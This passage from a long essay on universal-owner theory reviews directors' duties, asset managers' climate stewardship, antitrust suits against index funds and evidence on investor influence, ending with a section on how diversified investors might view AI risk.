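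In 2021, BlackRock backed a proposal that Exxon report on whether its lobbying was consistent with the Paris climate agreement. BlackRock cited the risk to Exxon's reputation. Kahan and Rock think the proposal's real purpose was to benefit the public and other companies by stopping Exxon from lobbying against the agreement. Concern for reputation may justify a report, but it could hardly justify an emissions cut that destroys a fifth of the company's value.

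### *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*

James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to hold that directors owe duties to shareholders as diversified investors. Institutions owned 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them also held shares across much of the rest of the market. McRitchie alleged that Meta had put user engagement ahead of safety, damaging teenagers' mental health, public health and political debate. He argued that these harms slowed the economy and so cost Meta's shareholders money on their other investments.

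McRitchie also argued that Meta's directors had a conflict of interest and should therefore bear the burden of proving that their decisions were fair. They had to own Meta shares, and Mark Zuckerberg's stake was worth about $67.6 billion, so they would gain if Meta prospered at the economy's expense. McRitchie suggested that if the court thought the new duty too sweeping, it could try it out on companies big enough to affect the whole economy.

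Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* on 30 April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the company they direct. He wrote that no Delaware court had said this explicitly because it was so basic, but that many of the state Supreme Court's decisions depended on it and he had no power to overturn them. He also found that the directors' large holdings in Meta weren't a conflict of interest, since they gave the directors a reason to do what the law required.

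McRitchie had little scholarship to rely on. Several of the works he cited said that investors should think about their whole portfolios, which is a different matter from directors' duties, and one article argued for the single-firm rule. Laster also looked at work McRitchie hadn't cited. The law professor Henry Hu had proposed a duty to diversified shareholders in 1990 and withdrawn the proposal a year later.

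Laster took externalities more seriously, calling them McRitchie's strongest argument, but held that regulation should deal with them. Delaware supports regulation by forbidding directors to break the law for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain. If the state tried to police externalities through its company law, companies that disliked the result could incorporate elsewhere. That was a realistic worry. A Delaware court had already struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and six weeks after Laster's ruling, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's legal home to Texas.

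Under the opinion, reformers can instead seek a charter amendment requiring directors to manage the company for the benefit of diversified investors, and Laster drafted sample wording. But the board has to propose the amendment before shareholders can approve it. At Meta, it would also need Zuckerberg's support, because he held a majority of the votes with only 13.6 percent of the equity.

Few companies have taken even the milder step of becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the public and the people the company affects. Rissman knows of only two listed companies that have converted, neither since 2021. When campaigners proposed conversion at fifteen companies that year, they generally won 2 or 3 percent of the vote, with a high of 12 percent at Yelp. Diversified institutions own most of the shares in large American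 companies, so the proposals would probably have won more votes if those institutions wanted directors to look beyond the single firm. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a duty to the public is broader and vaguer than a duty to portfolios.

### What directors may do by choice

Gordon accepted the outcome but thought the opinion went too far in describing directors' duties. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), he argues that directors can't be forced to consider diversified investors' other holdings but are free to do so. The business judgment rule protects them, since courts won't second-guess a decision that directors make honestly, with reasonable care and without a conflict of interest.

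According to Gordon, boards already defer to diversified investors. They adopt standard governance rules that big investors like, even when they privately think another arrangement would suit the company better. They also avoid buying unrelated businesses. A company that makes both umbrellas and sunscreen is safer than one that makes only umbrellas, but investors who can buy shares in two separate companies don't need that safety and don't want to pay for it, though an employee or founder with everything in the umbrella company might.

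Gordon also points to controlling shareholders. In *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* (1971), an oil company that wanted cash for projects elsewhere had made its Venezuelan subsidiary pay out nearly all its profits as dividends, which left the subsidiary without money to expand. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because the minority shareholders received the same dividend per share. Gordon argues that if a controller's other investments can shape a company's policy, so can those of diversified shareholders.

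The comparison works less well for a costly emissions cut. Sinclair's minority shareholders at least got cash they could invest. When an oil company gives up profits, every shareholder loses the same amount per share, but only those with other holdings get anything back. Gordon is probably right that a board may avoid some harm at a modest cost, particularly if it can point to the company's long-term interests. Laster also allows for this, noting that a company that profoundly damages the economy will become a pariah and can't create lasting value for its own shareholders. A board that openly accepted a 20 percent fall in the share price to benefit other companies would take a much bigger legal risk.

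### When the board says no

In Rissman's example, the trustee who worries about low wages and carbon pollution meets with a company's board. The directors refuse to act, saying that higher wages and cleaner equipment would lower the long-term value of the shares. Both sides are fulfilling their legal duties. The trustee can then urge other shareholders to vote against the directors, but a director who loses such a vote may only have to offer to resign, and the board can reject the offer.

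Activist hedge funds are unlikely to help the trustee, because they make money when the target's share price rises and the trustee is asking for something that would lower it. Rissman still expects more campaigns against directors, perhaps followed by lawsuits, and calls it a paradox that one fiduciary's duty can defeat another's.

A trustee and a company's board can oppose each other while both do their duty, because they owe their duties to different parties. This is common, and lawyers on two sides of a case do the same. The law lets the board decide how to run the company, so the board prevails at first. The trustee can try to replace the board, but new directors would owe the same duty as the old ones, so winning the election would not entitle the trustee to the policy it wants.

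### Changing the rule for some companies

In 2014, John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon proposed changing directors' duties at banks and other financial firms whose failure would harm the whole system. As Kahan and Rock summarize the proposal, directors who focus only on their own firm take more risk than fully diversified shareholders would want, so their duties should extend to those shareholders' other holdings.

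Courts are lenient with directors who take business risks partly because diversified shareholders can absorb a failure and don't want timid management. That reason doesn't apply to a giant bank, so most of its shareholders should welcome the proposal's stricter duty to oversee risk, which would make directors more cautious. After a crisis, judges would still have to decide which risks had been excessive when the bank took them.

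Enriques and Romano (2022), in *Rewiring Corporate Law for an Interconnected World*, propose changing who has influence over directors. Diversified shareholders would have relatively more say at "central" companies, which are those that can damage the whole economy. At other companies, the law would favour shareholders who want the company to maximize its own value, because investors who own competing companies could otherwise weaken competition.

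The central companies fall into three groups. International regulators publish a list of financial institutions whose failure would threaten the system. Emissions data show which companies matter most for the climate. For the wider economy, researchers can map who supplies whom and look for companies whose troubles would spread. In one study that Enriques and Romano cite, shocks to the 100 largest American companies explained about a third of the fluctuations in the country's GDP.

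Their example is the rule on disclosing large shareholdings. An investor who buys more than 5 percent of an American company and wants to influence it must disclose the stake within five business days; the limit was ten days when they wrote. The announcement usually raises the share price, so a hedge fund makes most of its profit on shares it bought before the announcement.

Suppose a hedge fund could raise the value of a $10 billion company by 5 percent with a campaign that costs $30 million. If the fund can buy 8 percent of the shares before disclosing its stake, it gains $40 million and goes ahead. If it has to stop at 5 percent, it gains only $25 million and doesn't run the campaign. Enriques and Romano therefore favor stricter disclosure rules for central companies, where the campaign might endanger everyone else, and looser rules for other companies.

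This would make it harder for an activist to push a big bank into risky lending, but it would not make an oil company cut its output. It would also shield incompetent managers at central companies from investors who want to replace them. Enriques and Romano acknowledge that the large index managers who would gain influence have weak incentives to use it.

Kahan and Rock doubt that any broad reform of directors' duties will happen, because the employees and managers of companies that would shrink would fight it. A coalition strong enough to beat them could instead pass a carbon tax, which would also bind companies that have no public shareholders. And if only listed companies had to make sacrifices for other people's portfolios, more companies would choose not to list. This is a strong argument against a general duty, but a weaker one against a special duty for big banks, which are already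 subject to special rules and can't easily escape them by going private.

### One manager, many clients

An asset manager is also accountable to the clients in its energy funds. Kahan and Rock give figures for two such funds, which can be used to calculate how Condon's 20 percent fall in Exxon and Chevron shares would affect each fund.

| Energy fund | Size | Share in Exxon and Chevron | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
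| BlackRock | $2.0 billion | 38.9% | 7.8%, or about $155 million |
| Vanguard | $4.8 billion | 38.1% | 7.6%, or about $365 million |

BlackRock then held about $3.6 trillion of American shares for its clients, so Condon's net gain of $3.4 billion is less than 0.1 percent of their value. Investors in broad funds would barely notice a gain that small. Those in the energy fund would certainly see their loss, and could argue that BlackRock had sacrificed them for other clients. Although the total gain is much larger than the energy fund's loss, a fiduciary can't justify harming one client because it helps another.

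The manager could let each fund vote its own shares, with the energy fund opposing the cut and the index fund supporting it. This respects both duties, but it splits the firm's votes and doesn't help in private meetings, where a company wants to know what BlackRock as a whole thinks. The manager could also let clients cast the votes. According to Rissman, clients complain that they have far fewer staff for this work and much less access to executives than the managers do.

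BlackRock and State Street have also begun to offer separate stewardship to clients who ask for it. Under its version, BlackRock may vote against directors of a company that fails to carry out its own commitment to a low-carbon economy. Separate stewardship comes closest to solving the problem, because it binds only the clients who want it. But it applies only to those clients' shares, and American regulation discourages large managers from using them forcefully. Under guidance that Securities and Exchange Commission staff issued in February 2025, a manager that puts too much pressure on a company may have to file much more burdensome reports on its holdings. Rissman says that, as a result, neither firm presses American companies hard.

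Clients also disagree about what they want. In 2025 New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, recommended that the city's pension funds seek new bids for $43 billion that BlackRock managed, because he thought the firm was doing too little about climate change. Texas had earlier blacklisted BlackRock for doing too much, so no single policy could have satisfied both.

### Common owners and competition

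Competition law poses a further risk, because investors who can make companies pollute less can also make them compete less. The debate over "common ownership", in which the same investors hold large stakes in rival companies, grew after a study of American airlines by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that ticket prices tended to rise on routes where the competing airlines' owners overlapped more. Other economists reanalysed the airline data and concluded that common ownership was not the cause. In later work that Kahan and Rock cite, Azar and Xavier Vives attributed the original result to owners who were less diversified than universal owners.

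An investor who owns only airlines gains from higher fares, but one who owns the whole market also owns the companies that pay those fares when their staff travel. Passengers who own no shares lose from higher fares in either case.

It is also unclear how common owners would cause higher prices. Some researchers think these owners reward executives less for beating competitors, though others have found the opposite. Perhaps the owners just don't press companies to compete. Direct pressure is rarer, but Enriques and Romano describe a meeting at which leading investors, including Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, urged drug company executives to do more to defend their prices. Enriques and Romano doubt that anyone will ever settle how common ownership affects competition, since investors who wanted less competition would have to hide their intent.

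Investors who want companies to pollute less are usually open about it, but the effect on customers can be the same. Suppose ten coal companies each sell 100 million tons a year at $15 a ton, and each ton costs $12 to mine. Each company makes a profit of $300 million a year. The table shows what happens to one of them if it sells 10 million fewer tons a year.

| Who cuts output by a tenth | Price per ton | Profit of a company that cuts |
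|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $15 | $300 million |
| One company alone | $15 | $270 million |
| All ten | $17 | $450 million |

A joint cut in output helps the climate, prevents leakage among the ten and raises their profits by half, but it is also what a cartel would do. Getting all the competitors to cut together is therefore both the universal owner's best answer to leakage and the step most likely to break competition law. A court can't easily tell from the output figures whether the owners wanted lower emissions or higher profits. In 2022 a group of Republican senators warned 51 law firms in a letter that their clients' joint climate efforts might violate antitrust law.

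### *Texas v. BlackRock*

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. The states alleged that the three asset managers had acquired large stakes in competing coal companies, including about 30 percent of Peabody Energy between them, and had used their votes and shared climate commitments to push those companies to mine less. The states said this had raised the price of coal and electricity while the coal companies' profits grew. The managers denied the allegations.

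The states rely mainly on two federal laws. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. The Clayton Act forbids buying shares when this may substantially lessen competition, but exempts investors who hold the shares solely as an investment and don't use them to reduce competition. Index managers had long relied on that exemption. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told the court that the exemption does not protect a shareholder who uses its influence to reduce an industry's output.

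In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed a few of the state-law claims and allowed the main antitrust claims to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't show that the managers colluded or that they caused coal output to fall. But minority shareholders can face years of litigation over climate stewardship, even if none of them controls a coal company. That risk gives a manager that earns a tiny fee on any gain a powerful reason to do less stewardship.

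Bernd (2026), in *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*, reports that BlackRock has since won back the state's Republican leaders while investing heavily in data centers and in gas plants to power them.

Gordon answers the antitrust critics that reducing systematic risk, for example by making a banking crisis less likely, protects consumers as well as portfolios, whereas the weaker competition they fear would take money from consumers. Kahan and Rock draw the same distinction. The distinction works well for banks, since a vote against reckless lending costs borrowers little and spares the public a crisis. A cut in coal output is harder to defend this way, because customers pay more for electricity now and most of the benefit goes to other people, many in other countries or not yet born.

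Whether that benefit counts depends partly on where the investors are. American courts generally ask whether an agreement harms competition in the market concerned, and they don't accept cleaner air as a reason to fix output. Britain's competition regulator is more flexible. Its 2023 guidance lets companies defending an agreement to fight climate change count the benefits to all British consumers, not just those who buy the product.

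American law does leave investors one safe way to act together. Courts have long protected joint efforts to persuade the government to pass a law, even one that would restrict competition. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street can't safely agree on how much coal Peabody should mine, but they could jointly ask Congress for a carbon tax.

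## What universal owners have done and with what effect

The fourth premise is that a fund can get a company to do less harm. Gosling breaks this into three steps. The investor has to do something that the company notices, the managers have to respond by changing what the company does, and others must not undo the improvement, for instance by buying the dirty business and running it as before. Investors have several tools, but most fail at one of these steps.

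### Selling shares and refusing new money

*Divestment and Engagement* (2024) explains that advocates of divestment, or selling shares in polluters, hope to deprive those companies of capital and leave more of it for clean energy. But when a fund sells $100 million of Exxon shares, the money comes from another investor, and Exxon's oil fields and bank balance stay the same. The fund's votes also pass to the buyer, who may not mind the pollution.

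Selling shares affects a company only if enough investors sell to lower the share price, which reduces what the company raises from each new share it issues. To raise $1 billion, it has to issue 10 million shares at $100 each, or 12.5 million at $80. At the lower price, existing owners give up more of the company and some projects stop being worthwhile. This has little effect on big oil companies, which mostly buy back their own shares and can buy more of them when the price falls.

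The evidence on how much selling a company's shares raises its cost of capital is mixed. Gosling estimates that selling could raise the return shareholders require by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, and cites a study in which it would take an increase of about 10 points to put the same pressure on the heaviest emitters as a carbon price of $100 a ton. Managers may not notice smaller changes. In another study, over 60 percent of them left the return they demand from new projects unchanged for as long as five years, even as interest rates moved. Selling can also backfire, since a polluting company that is short of cash may cut its green projects first.

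Refusing to lend, or to buy new bonds, is more direct because the company is asking for the money. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that restricted lending to the coal industry. They found that power companies that depended on those banks were 41 percent more likely to retire a coal plant early. Gosling estimates that about 3 percent of plants would have closed each year anyway, so the policies led to roughly one more closure a year for every 80 plants. Coal is also an easy case because it needs a lot of outside capital and was already in decline in rich countries. An oil company that pays for its wells out of profits can ignore a lender's refusal.

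### Cleaner portfolios and cleaner companies

Suppose a fund has $50 million in a coal company and $50 million in a software company, and its stakes account for 50,000 and 500 tons of emissions a year respectively. If it sells the coal stake and puts the money into the software company, its portfolio's emissions fall from 50,500 tons to 1,000, a cut of 98 percent. But another investor now owns the coal shares, and the coal company emits as much as before.

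According to research that Gosling cites, the carbon intensity of institutional investors' portfolios has dropped significantly over a decade, but emissions have not. Industrial polluters have likewise generally improved their records after environmental incidents by selling plants, and total pollution has not fallen.

A study of investors' influence therefore has to distinguish companies that changed because of their owners from companies that were already clean, or about to become so, when the owners chose them. Index funds are useful for this because they don't choose which companies to hold. *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) compared companies' emissions with the stakes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held in them. An earlier version of the study (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) used 42,193 yearly observations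 of companies in 24 countries between 2005 and 2018. Among large companies in the MSCI World index, an increase of 2.1 percentage points in the three managers' combined stake (one standard deviation for a given company) was associated with emissions about 2 percent lower. The link appeared only where the stake was above 3 or 4 percent, and it did not appear among smaller companies outside the index.

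The researchers compared each company with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between clean and dirty companies. They also looked at companies near the boundary between two American indexes, the Russell 1000 for large companies and the Russell 2000 for smaller ones. A company that only just drops into the Russell 2000 becomes one of the biggest in it, so funds that track that index buy more of its shares whatever its emissions are. Emissions also fell after these increases. This is the study's best evidence that the managers had some influence, though it isn't conclusive. Gosling points out that the 2 percent effect is a one-off and that a company could have achieved it by selling a dirty plant.

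### Private talks with companies

Most stewardship happens in private meetings, where an investor asks for a change and the company listens because the investor has votes. BlackRock's reports list nearly 7,000 such engagements on climate risk from 2020 to 2024. *Climate Risk Engagements* (Derrien, Garel and colleagues, 2025) follows companies that BlackRock approached in 2020 or 2021 and compares them with companies it did not.

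| Outcome | Change after BlackRock's approach, relative to other companies |
|---|---|
| Committing to a science-based emissions target | up 4.4 percentage points |
| Answering a voluntary climate questionnaire | up 20 percentage points |
| Emissions per dollar of sales | down 6.5 percentage points, about a tenth of a standard deviation |
| Total emissions | no detectable fall |

BlackRock mostly chose to approach big emitters that were also under pressure from others. The results held when the researchers left out companies that the other two big managers, campaign groups or investor coalitions had targeted. BlackRock's talks about social issues had no effect on climate policies, which also suggests that the climate talks mattered. But another study, which Derrien and colleagues cite, covered a longer period and found no significant link between the three managers' engagements and emissions.

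A field experiment by Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel avoids selection bias. As Gosling describes it, an index provider wrote to 300 companies, picked at random from 1,227, and told them to set a science-based target if they wanted to stay in its climate indexes. A year later, 21 percent of them had committed to a target, compared with 15.7 percent of the rest, or about 16 extra companies. Because the companies were picked at random, this is the most convincing evidence that investors can influence companies at all, but it covers only commitments, not whether companies met them. The experiment also left out many of the largest emitters, for which a commitment would have cost the most.

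Japan's GPIF had an index manager press companies on environmental issues on its behalf. The companies' environmental scores from one ratings firm rose by 0.3 on a five-point scale, but their scores from another did not improve. The first firm gives more weight to disclosure, which the manager had often asked for.

The studies Gosling reviews have a more basic limitation as evidence for the universal-owner argument. When an engagement succeeds, the company's shares usually do well afterwards or become less risky, so the investor was probably asking for something good for the company, which a shareholder with no other investments would also have wanted. In Condon's example, Exxon would have to accept a loss for the sake of other companies, and these studies don't show that any investor has got a company to do that.

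Investors could try to motivate executives by tying their pay to environmental targets. In one study of this practice, environmental scores improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Typically, about 20 percent of an executive's pay depends on such targets and most of it comes in shares, so an executive who cut profits to meet the targets would usually lose money.

### Climate Action 100+

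Climate Action 100+, which investors launched in December 2017, is the largest attempt to stop funds from free-riding on each other's campaigns. Its members divide up the world's biggest corporate emitters, and a small group of investors leads the talks with each one. It grew from 225 members to more than 700 by 2023, when they owned an average of 19.5 percent of the companies' shares. Earlier research was encouraging. Joint engagements on environmental and social issues had succeeded almost half the time, compared with 13 percent of all engagements on those issues, though many of the goals were modest.

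*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) tests the coalition's effect by comparing companies it targeted with big emitters it left out. The coalition took its first 100 companies from one database's emissions ranking. Such rankings are so unreliable that only 46 of these companies appear in the top 100 of a rival database. Whether a big emitter made the list was therefore partly luck, so those that missed it make a good comparison group. In 2018 the coalition added another 61 companies by its own judgment, without publishing clear criteria.

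The coalition had no detectable effect on how much companies wrote about climate change in their annual reports, or on their emissions per unit of output up to 2022. The emissions estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The coalition did seem to affect the targets companies set for later years. The table gives the change in planned emissions per unit of output, in standard deviations, where a negative number means a more ambitious target.

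| Target year | First 100 companies | 61 companies added later |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | −0.13, not significant | −0.61 |
| 2050 | −0.42, weakly significant | −1.16 |

Neither group set clearly better targets for 2025, when the executives who made the promises might still have been in their jobs and accountable for them. The effect was also much larger among companies that the investors had picked themselves, perhaps because those companies were going to set targets anyway. Hastreiter, who interviewed coalition members, also gives an explanation more favorable to the investors, which is that choosing companies likely to respond is part of doing the job well. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

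The size of the members' combined stake made no clear difference, even though the coalition advertises its members' trillions in assets. This result differs from the pattern Azar and colleagues found for index managers.

An earlier study by Chuah and others found that the coalition's companies did reduce their carbon intensity, but it measured emissions against financial figures, which can mislead. When energy prices jumped in 2022, oil companies' emissions per dollar of sales fell even though they were emitting more. The same problem could explain part of the fall that followed BlackRock's talks. Hastreiter instead measured emissions against physical output, such as tons of steel, and included emissions from customers' use of the products where these were important.

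Hastreiter works for the research centre that supplies the coalition with data, which if anything makes the disappointing result more credible. But the coalition did not explicitly ask for emissions cuts until 2023, after the emissions data end. And if the coalition shifted expectations across whole industries, the comparison companies would have improved too, and the effect would not show up in the study.

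### Votes and shareholder proposals

Investors vote on company directors, who usually run unopposed but still suffer some embarrassment if they lose support. Universal owners could vote against the directors of the companies that do the most damage to the rest of their portfolios, but there is little sign that the largest owners do so systematically. Research on voting records up to 2017 found that the three big index managers generally sided with management. Derrien and colleagues found that BlackRock was more likely to support directors at companies it was talking to about climate risk, and less likely to support other shareholders' climate proposals there. It became tougher on directors when a company did nothing after the talks. This is a sensible way to make talks effective, but it punishes companies for ignoring BlackRock rather than for how much harm they cause.

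The Shareholder Commons, an American non-profit organisation, files shareholder proposals that ask companies to disclose the costs they impose on the rest of the economy. In one year these won an average of 11 percent of outside shareholders' votes, according to Sustainable Investor's *A New System for Stewardship*. Most diversified investors evidently did not support them, as with the proposals to turn companies into public benefit corporations. Some may have objected to the wording, and the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote said they could not tell whether their clients were diversified. The organisation also worked with HESTA, an Australian pension fund for health and community workers, and the French asset manager Amundi on a proposal asking the meat company Tyson Foods to follow the World Health Organization's guidance on antibiotics in animals. Heavy use of antibiotics in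 livestock breeds resistant bacteria, and HESTA said that resistance could reduce annual GDP by nearly 4 percent by 2050.

Most shareholder proposals are only advisory, but managers often follow those that win. In November 2021 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unexpectedly made it much harder for companies to keep climate proposals off the ballot, and the number of environmental proposals rose. Because the change was a surprise, researchers can use it to test whether more proposals lead to lower emissions. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that high emitters then cut their emissions, pledged to cut them, or invested more in cleaner technology.

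Yet high emitters' shares fell by 1.6 percent after the announcement, a loss of about $26 billion. The researchers put the cost of executives' time spent on extra proposals at only tens of millions of dollars. They think investors took the change as a sign of stricter climate laws to come. In support of this, the companies whose shares fell most in 2021 tended to do better when Donald Trump, who had promised to reverse such policies, won the 2024 election. If they are right, the prospect of regulation affected share prices far more than the proposals themselves did. In November 2025 the SEC announced that it would largely stop ruling on whether companies may exclude a proposal.

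### Engine No. 1 and Exxon

Replacing directors is the most forceful thing shareholders can do. In December 2020, Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund that owned about 0.02 percent of Exxon Mobil, announced four candidates for the company's board. It argued that Exxon had earned poor returns on expensive oil projects and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, supported the campaign from the start. In May 2021, shareholders elected three of the four candidates, with votes from the three big index managers.

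The result showed that a tiny investor can win if the largest ones agree with it. But Engine No. 1 based its case on Exxon's own value and did not ask shareholders to accept a loss on Exxon to benefit their other holdings, so its success doesn't show that a campaign like Condon's could win.

Exxon's later record was mixed at best. In January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. That excludes emissions from the fuel its customers burn, which make up most of the total. In 2024 it bought Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Its oil and gas production rose from the equivalent of 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024. It also sued Arjuna Capital, an investor that had filed a proposal for faster emissions cuts.

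Part of that growth came from wells that Pioneer would have run anyway, so the growth overstates what Exxon added to the world's emissions. Nobody knows what the old board would have done. Still, three new directors on a board of about a dozen did not stop Exxon from expanding, and like the other directors, they owed their duty to Exxon.

### The managers withdraw

The big managers' enthusiasm peaked around the time of the Exxon vote. In December 2022 Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members had pledged to work toward net-zero portfolios. In February 2024 the asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. In January 2025 BlackRock left the net-zero initiative, which suspended its activities a few days later.

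BlackRock's climate engagements peaked in 2022. Derrien and colleagues report that the firm then concentrated on industries where climate change matters most to companies' finances. In a March 2025 lecture reviewed by the European Corporate Governance Institute, Madison Condon said that American antitrust suits had discouraged investors even though the suits might fail in court.

Climate Action 100+ still had more than 600 members in July 2025. The members that left managed a lot of money, but if the size of members' stakes made little difference to companies, losing some of those stakes may not matter much either. The departures are better evidence about the managers. Although the economics of climate damage had not changed between 2021 and 2025, the managers responded to changes in political pressure and some clients' wishes.

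### Gosling's two tests

Gosling's 2025 article applies its two tests to investors' climate goals. One test is whether reaching the goal would help the portfolio. There is good evidence that portfolios would benefit from holding warming below 2°C instead of letting it reach about 3°C, but the benefit of the stricter 1.5°C limit, which most investor alliances adopted, is less certain.

The financial case for limiting warming to 1.5°C relies on tipping points, at which warming sets off irreversible changes. To matter to a pension fund, such a change has to come soon, happen fast and damage companies' earnings. If Greenland's ice sheet melted, the sea would rise by about seven metres, but over at least a thousand years. In one analysis of 16 possible tipping points, only half could both begin below 2°C of warming and play out within 500 years, and 500 years is far longer than any pension scheme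 plans for. A fund that invests as if the world will meet the 1.5°C limit also risks losing money when the world misses it. In a poll of climate scientists, fewer than 5 percent of respondents expected warming to stay within that limit.

Gosling correctly concludes that investors' effects would have to be orders of magnitude larger to make companies bear the full cost of their emissions, but the fourth premise, on whether investors can bring the goal about, requires less than that. In Condon's example, a 40 percent cut at Exxon and Chevron was worth $9.7 billion to BlackRock's portfolio. A lasting cut of 2 percent would then be worth about $485 million, or half of that if competitors replaced half the oil. If the companies achieved it by fixing leaks at almost no cost, the gain would be many times the cost of the talks that persuaded them. The premise would be true for that campaign, even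 though the campaign would barely help the climate.

Gosling finds four kinds of action best supported:

1. Talk to companies about realistic changes that fit their own long-term success, preferably together with other investors and where clean technology is close to being competitive.
2. Support effective climate policy, and press companies to lobby in line with what they say in public.
3. Put a limited amount, for example up to 5 percent of the portfolio, into investments that credibly reduce climate risk. New money makes a difference to a small company that struggles to raise it, as it does not to Exxon.
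4. Build climate risks into investment models, so that prices reflect them better.

Gosling admits that some of these depend more on judgment than on the best evidence. The first is also close to what any good shareholder would do, diversified or not. Rissman, in *WWFD (what would a fiduciary do)?*, rejects the advice to keep objectives modest. Docherty agrees that talking to companies can't decarbonise markets by itself, but would also have investors apply pressure through banks and be willing to sell their holdings. The evidence on coal lending gives some support for working through banks, but the evidence on selling gives very little support for doing that.

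Condon suggested in the same lecture that investors pay more attention to the demand for dirty products. In the First Movers Coalition, companies such as Amazon and Maersk promise to buy low-carbon industrial materials. This approach leads to less leakage, because a competitor can't take over sales to a customer who no longer wants the product.

### Asking governments to act

Goshen and Hamdani conclude in *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* that stewardship is a very poor substitute for environmental regulation. A universal owner that accepts this could lobby for regulation, which would bind every company, but the industries that stood to lose would lobby against it.

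Few pension funds have tried hard to influence public policy. According to Lukomnik, who once oversaw investments for New York City's pension systems, asset owners rarely employ lobbyists. Some asset managers do, but usually to advance their own business. Contracts between owners and managers seldom mention public policy, and two stewardship specialists at different managers independently suggested that they should. Lukomnik thinks pension funds have an advantage that other lobbies can't match, because thousands or even millions of members depend on the economy for their retirement. Those members don't all want the same laws, so a fund would need to be careful about claiming to speak for them.

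Large owners still warn about systemic risk. In November 2026, representatives of 40 big investors met privately at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey. They included Singapore's Temasek, the Danish pension fund PFA and the British insurer Legal & General. Hedgeweek's *Pension funds warn climate change poses growing systemic risk to financial markets* reports that they warned of a growing threat to financial stability and called for stronger policies to support climate investment. Insurers added that some property could become impossible to insure, which would hurt the banks that lend against it. Much of the discussion was about making projects in emerging markets safe enough for institutional investors, who can ask for this more comfortably than for a tax on companies they already own.

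Olaf Sleijpen, the president of the Dutch central bank, argued that the main obstacle was a lack of credible long-term government policy, not a shortage of capital. He estimated that early, coordinated action could limit the cost of the transition to about 0.5 percent of world GDP by 2030, compared with 1.3 percent after a three-year delay. He also said that governments and central banks could not leave the problem to private investors alone.

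## Investors and the risks of AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the most that any company has raised in an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Many universal owners will hold the shares anyway, because index funds, including those in 401(k) plans, are likely to acquire them over time (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

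These owners already had a great deal of money in AI. Seven companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and SpaceXAI) make up roughly 20 percent of MSCI World, an index of the larger companies in developed countries, according to *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026).

### Three risks with one name

Investors use "AI risk" to mean a fall in AI shares, trouble at a single company, or harm to the economy or humanity.

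Valuation risk is the chance that AI shares fall because investors paid too much for them. If those seven companies lost half their value, an index fund would lose about 10 percent. But overpaying is not an externality, and an investor who fears a fall can hold fewer AI shares. The exception is a fall that ruins lenders. If AI companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, a crash could spread through the banks and resemble the crisis that Gordon wants index funds to help prevent.

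Company risk is the chance that a business loses money because its AI leaks customers' data, gives bad advice or breaks the law. Diversification protects investors from most of this risk. One company's fine hardly affects a fund with thousands of holdings, and its lost customers often go to another company in the portfolio.

Wider harm is damage that AI does to the economy or to humanity, from large-scale cyberattacks to human extinction. The developer doesn't bear all of this harm, and investors can't remove it by diversifying. Universal-owner theory applies only to the part of wider harm that affects an investor's portfolio. The *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) from SHARE, a Canadian investor group, makes a similar distinction. It separates risks to single assets from risks across whole sectors or regions, and considers an investment's effects on society separately from both.

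Developments that benefit AI shares may harm everyone else. Caldecott, who works on sustainable finance at Oxford, and Jakob Thomä describe four possible futures.

| | AI investments keep their value | AI investments lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm to society | Goldilocks | Luddite |
| Serious harm to society | Gilded Cage | Icarus |

In the Luddite future, regulation, public hostility and poor economics hold AI back, so society avoids harm from AI but shareholders do badly. In the Gilded Cage, AI spreads and does serious harm, leaving a two-tier economy in which investors do well. A fund that considered only its returns would prefer the Gilded Cage, unless the harm reduced the value of its other holdings.

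Restraint would also cost such a fund far more in AI than in oil. If a slowdown in AI development cut the value of the seven companies by 20 percent, a fund tracking MSCI World would lose about 4 percent. In Condon's example, the same percentage fall at Exxon and Chevron cost BlackRock less than 0.2 percent of the value of its American shares. For the fund to break even, the AI slowdown would have to raise the value of its other holdings by 5 percent, or lower the chance of losing everything by about 4 percentage points. Better security or an outside audit would cost the companies much less, so the premise that an owner can reduce harm at a profit holds far more easily for precautions than for a slowdown.

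### From fossil fuels to other catastrophes

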